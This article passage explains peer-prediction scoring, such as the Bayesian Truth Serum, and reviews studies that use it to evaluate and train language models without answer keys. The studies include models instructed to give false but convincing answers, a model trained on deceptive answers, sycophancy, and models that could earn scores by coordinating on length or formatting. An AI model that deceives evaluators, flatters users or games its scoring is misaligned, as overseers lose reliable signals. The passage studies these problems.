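Papers reviewed by two independent human committees would allow a better test of a panel's scores. The NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58, so a panel whose scores correlated that well with either committee's would be doing as well as a second human committee. By the usual correction for noise, even a perfect measure of the quality that both committees recognise would correlate with one committee's scores at only about 0.76. An evaluator could also check how the second committee judged the papers on which the panel contradicted the first. If the second committee usually sided with the panel, the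 first committee's decisions were probably the unusual ones, but if it usually sided with the first committee, the panel was probably missing something both committees saw.

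## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Two committees can agree because they see the same merits in a paper, or because their members give the answers they expect from one another. Giving the expected answer becomes more likely when agreement is rewarded, as it is when developers train a model to match a panel. Economists faced this problem in surveys and peer grading, which often have no answer key, and developed methods called peer prediction. These score an answer by how much it reveals about other people's answers, not by whether it matches them.

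### Why a reward for matching encourages conformity

Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and pays $1 to anyone whose answer matches a randomly chosen respondent's. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people guess Philadelphia. If a respondent knows the capital is Harrisburg but expects 80% of the others to say yes, her expected payment is 80 cents for saying yes and 20 cents for saying no, which gives her a reason to hide what she knows. Weighting judges by their agreement with the panel can similarly penalise a correct minority.

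### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004, the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that earlier methods worked only if the organiser knew the respondents' shared prior, meaning the probabilities they would all assign before forming their own opinions. Asking for the prediction removes that requirement.

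An answer earns points for being more common than people predicted. If a share $\bar{x}_k$ of respondents give answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, each person who gave that answer receives

$$\ln \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

Respondents also receive a score for their predictions, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with figures for the Philadelphia question in *Consensus is Not Verification*. In their figures, 80% of respondents say yes and predict that 95% will say yes. The other 20% know the capital, say no, and correctly predict that 80% will say yes.

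| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Points for the answer | Points for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 91.8% | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| No | 20% | 6.6% | +1.11 | 0 |

The correct minority now scores higher. The scoring rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Those who believe the answer is no expect 20% of people to agree, while those who believe it is yes expect only 5% to say no. Each group should therefore expect its own answer to be more common than people predict on average. Prelec proved that, in a large population with a shared prior, nobody can gain by being the only one to answer dishonestly.

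The example also works only if the minority knows both the right answer and how few others know it. If the yes group had predicted that 70% would answer yes, and the no group had predicted 60%, yes would have been the surprisingly common answer and would have scored 0.16 points, compared with −0.46 for no. Models that share a mistake but don't recognise how alike they are would produce this pattern.

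### Looking for surprising answers from models

An evaluator can also choose an answer by the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the one whose share of the votes exceeds the share that voters predicted on average. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the rule on yes-or-no questions with five open models from three families, drawing 25 answers from each model. Neither this rule nor four others, including majority voting, consistently beat a single answer. On questions about events after the models' training, all five rules did no better than chance.

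Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The exam's makers had discarded questions that leading models could answer, so models tend to do badly on the rest. But an evaluator without an answer key couldn't have known to reverse the rule for these questions and not for others.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu tested the method on four models judging 871 pieces of code review. Every version of Bayesian truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. Liu notes that the models aren't strategic respondents and largely share their training data, so the theory's assumptions fit them poorly.

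An earlier study, *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), had better results when it adapted the idea to the probabilities that a single model gives to different answers. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by up to 24 percentage points. Preferring an answer other than the most familiar one is especially likely to help on that test, because its questions involve popular misconceptions.

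### Source, target and expert

The serum works only on answers that fall into categories, so it can't score an explanation or an essay directly. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to whole written answers. Several participant models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, predicts what they wrote. The expert can be much weaker than the participants, and it never judges which answer is better.

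In each round, one participant is the source, whose answer is under evaluation, and another is the target. If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are their answers, and $P$ is the probability the expert assigns, the source's score is

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

The first term uses the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer when given the source's answer, and the second uses the probability it assigns without the source's answer. The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's easier to predict. Each participant serves as both source and target, and its final score is its average as source.

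In slides about the paper, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, although the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. Going around the larger circle adds one turn. The setters of an American college entrance exam got this question wrong in 1982.

To score a source on this question, the researchers give the expert a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who work independently. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the circle question with the source's answer as Alice's. The researchers add the target's answer as Bob's and calculate the probability that the expert would write it. They repeat this with a prompt that leaves Alice out.

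Suppose the expert gives Bob a 20% chance of answering 4 and an 80% chance of answering 3. If Alice answered 4, the chance that Bob does too rises to 40%. If she answered 3, it falls to 15%. These invented probabilities give Alice the following scores:

| Alice's answer | Bob answers 4 | Bob answers 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.69 | −0.29 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.06 |

Matching on 4 earns much more than matching on 3, because the expert already expected Bob to say 3. If Alice believes the answer is 4 and shares the expert's estimates, she thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob will say 3. A reward for matching would encourage her to say 3 too. Under peer prediction, she expects 0.10 points for answering 4 and −0.08 for answering 3, so she does better by being honest.

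### What the guarantee requires

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing its answer alone, and that no other equilibrium gives higher scores. The proof requires all participants and experts to share a prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to every combination of answers, and their beliefs differ only because each participant also knows its own answer.

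The experts must also report their probabilities honestly. The method can reward them for this with a second score, $\log P(A_t \mid A_s) + \log P(A_t)$, which is highest on average when an expert reports its true probabilities. The experiments didn't train the experts with this score, and relied instead on evidence that small models tend not to deceive. But an honest expert can still have badly wrong probabilities, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

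Models with different training data won't share a prior exactly. A second theorem allows their priors to differ if they all come from the same distribution and don't differ too widely. With enough participants and experts, a participant can then gain at most a small amount, $\epsilon$, by being dishonest. For example, suppose a question has four options and every model gives each option at least a 1% chance. In the worst case, keeping the possible gain below 0.1 points with 95% probability would take about 7,500 participants and as many experts. The main experiments used one expert and a handful of participants, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

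Both theorems concern honesty, not correctness. A participant that mistakenly believes the circle turns three times still does best by saying so.

### Honest and deceptive answers

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. They had some participants answer honestly and instructed others to give false but very convincing answers. In one experiment, two copies of the same model answered each question, one honestly and one deceptively. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, and only one combination fell below the 50% expected by chance.

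A small model acting as an ordinary judge, scoring answers from 1 to 10, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still separated honest from deceptive answers when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert model, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies on witnesses more than a capable one, who can work out much of the case alone, so honest testimony helps the weak juror more and false testimony does more damage. This is plausible, but the pairs of copies don't show such a clear trend. Averaged over the six participant models, the honest copy won 74% of the time with Qwen 2.5 7B as the expert, slightly more than with any of the smaller experts.

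The researchers also measured how well the scores tracked whether individual answers were correct. The participating models had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction's correlation with correctness | Model judge's correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
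| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was better with small models, but the best judge beat the best expert. With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The juror comparison can explain a near-zero correlation with a strong expert, but not a negative correlation. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations throughout to correctness having only two values. That can't be the main reason, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of 0.80 with correctness.

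They recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. An evaluator who follows this advice still needs some labels, though not for the questions that matter most. The method also takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor for the full set of questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

### Training a deceptive model to be truthful

Peer prediction scores can also serve as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then generated new answers with four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and had a 135-million-parameter expert score them. Finally, they trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each.

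The Llama that had been taught to deceive recovered most of its lost accuracy after training on the prediction scores. Training on a judge's scores helped less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the expert. Training on the prediction scores had little effect on the accuracy of an ordinary Llama. Three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest, which made it easier for honest answers to score well.

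### When the others share the mistake

Subtracting the expert's original expectation gives peer prediction some protection against common mistakes. In the circle example, a participant that answers 4 outscores one that answers 3 whenever more than about 26% of the targets answer 4, whereas a majority vote would select 4 only if more than half of them did.

But the protection fails when the mistake is common enough. If every target answers 3, a participant that also answers 3 earns 0.06 points, and one that gives the correct answer loses 0.29. Even if an expert were certain that everyone would say 3, and so gave no credit for it, the correct answer still wouldn't earn points, because it wouldn't help predict the others. The correlated errors that reduced nine judges to about two effective votes therefore remain a problem.

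Qiu and colleagues came close to testing this by varying the number of deceptive models among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, and results were mixed with three. Peer prediction also worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three different families, which suggests that it does more than reward similarity to the majority.

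Deception is probably an easier test than a shared misconception. A model told to lie can choose among many false answers, and two such models may choose different ones. Models that have learned the same mistake will all give the same wrong answer for similar reasons, so each model's answer predicts the others well.

Results by subject are consistent with this worry. The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Shared misconceptions could produce a negative correlation, but so could an expert that assigns poor probabilities to answers to factual questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors differ more outside science and mathematics.

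Models' answers can predict one another even when a question has no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of 32 random characters and had them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. If an expert learned this pattern, it could use one model's choice to help predict another's, and both models would earn points for meaningless answers.

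### Follow-ups that train on surprise

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, August 2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user's opinion. The model answered each true-or-false question 64 times and predicted how often "true" would come up. Training then rewarded answers that were more common among the 64 than the model had predicted. After training, the small model SmolLM3-3B changed its answer under pressure on 4% of the test questions, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

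On the same test, three of four other models showed no significant improvement. The answers of the fourth, Phi-3, stopped depending on the questions, so they stayed the same whether or not the user had stated an opinion. Its accuracy fell to about 50% in both cases, and the researchers had to use the correct answers to pick an earlier version of Phi-3. A method that trained on correct answers also did slightly better on SmolLM3, using about one eightieth of the compute.

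Theoretical guarantees poorly predicted which reward would work. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried Robust BTS, which makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups, but it did not significantly reduce sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum, which has weaker guarantees and gives a larger reward for matching on a rare answer, worked about as well as the original BTS. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the larger reward for rarer answers causes the improvement, but they did only one training run for each method.

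If all 64 answers are the same and the model predicts this with certainty, every answer earns zero and the training has no effect. A unanimous mistake is then left uncorrected, which is still better than reinforcing it, as a reward for agreement would. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), moves back towards rewarding consensus. It has several models answer in turn and trains them according to how informative each response is about their combined answer, which may be wrong.

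### Style, helpfulness and cheap signals

Peer prediction is harder to justify for style or helpfulness. Qiu and colleagues scored full explanations, typically 300 to 1,000 words long, but they tested the method on questions that had correct answers. When participants give advice, there may be no fact that they have all observed. If half of them write warm replies and half write blunt ones, each reply helps predict the others in the same style. The scores would show that there are two styles, and perhaps which is easier to predict, but not which one helps the reader.

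A useful point that only one participant has noticed also adds little to that participant's score, because it doesn't help the expert predict anyone else's answer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this in their slides and suggest using a large and varied group, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one to know something. They call this a heuristic rather than a robust solution. A larger group gives participants a reason to share what they know, but a unique insight still goes unrewarded.

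People can also coordinate on something easier to see than quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that peer prediction can't rule this out when there are signals that take little effort to observe. For example, students grading essays could all base their grades on length and earn their rewards without reading the essays. Models could do the same with length or formatting.

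Their alternative is to have a trusted person, such as a teaching assistant, grade a few of the essays. Each student is randomly either rewarded for matching the trusted grade or given a fixed amount. This simpler rule gave stronger guarantees than a large set of peer-prediction methods and needed fewer trusted grades. Suppose careful reading matches the trusted grade 90% of the time and guessing matches it 50% of the time. If students can earn a $10 bonus for matching on one essay in ten, careful reading earns them an average of 40 cents more per essay than guessing, whatever the other students do.
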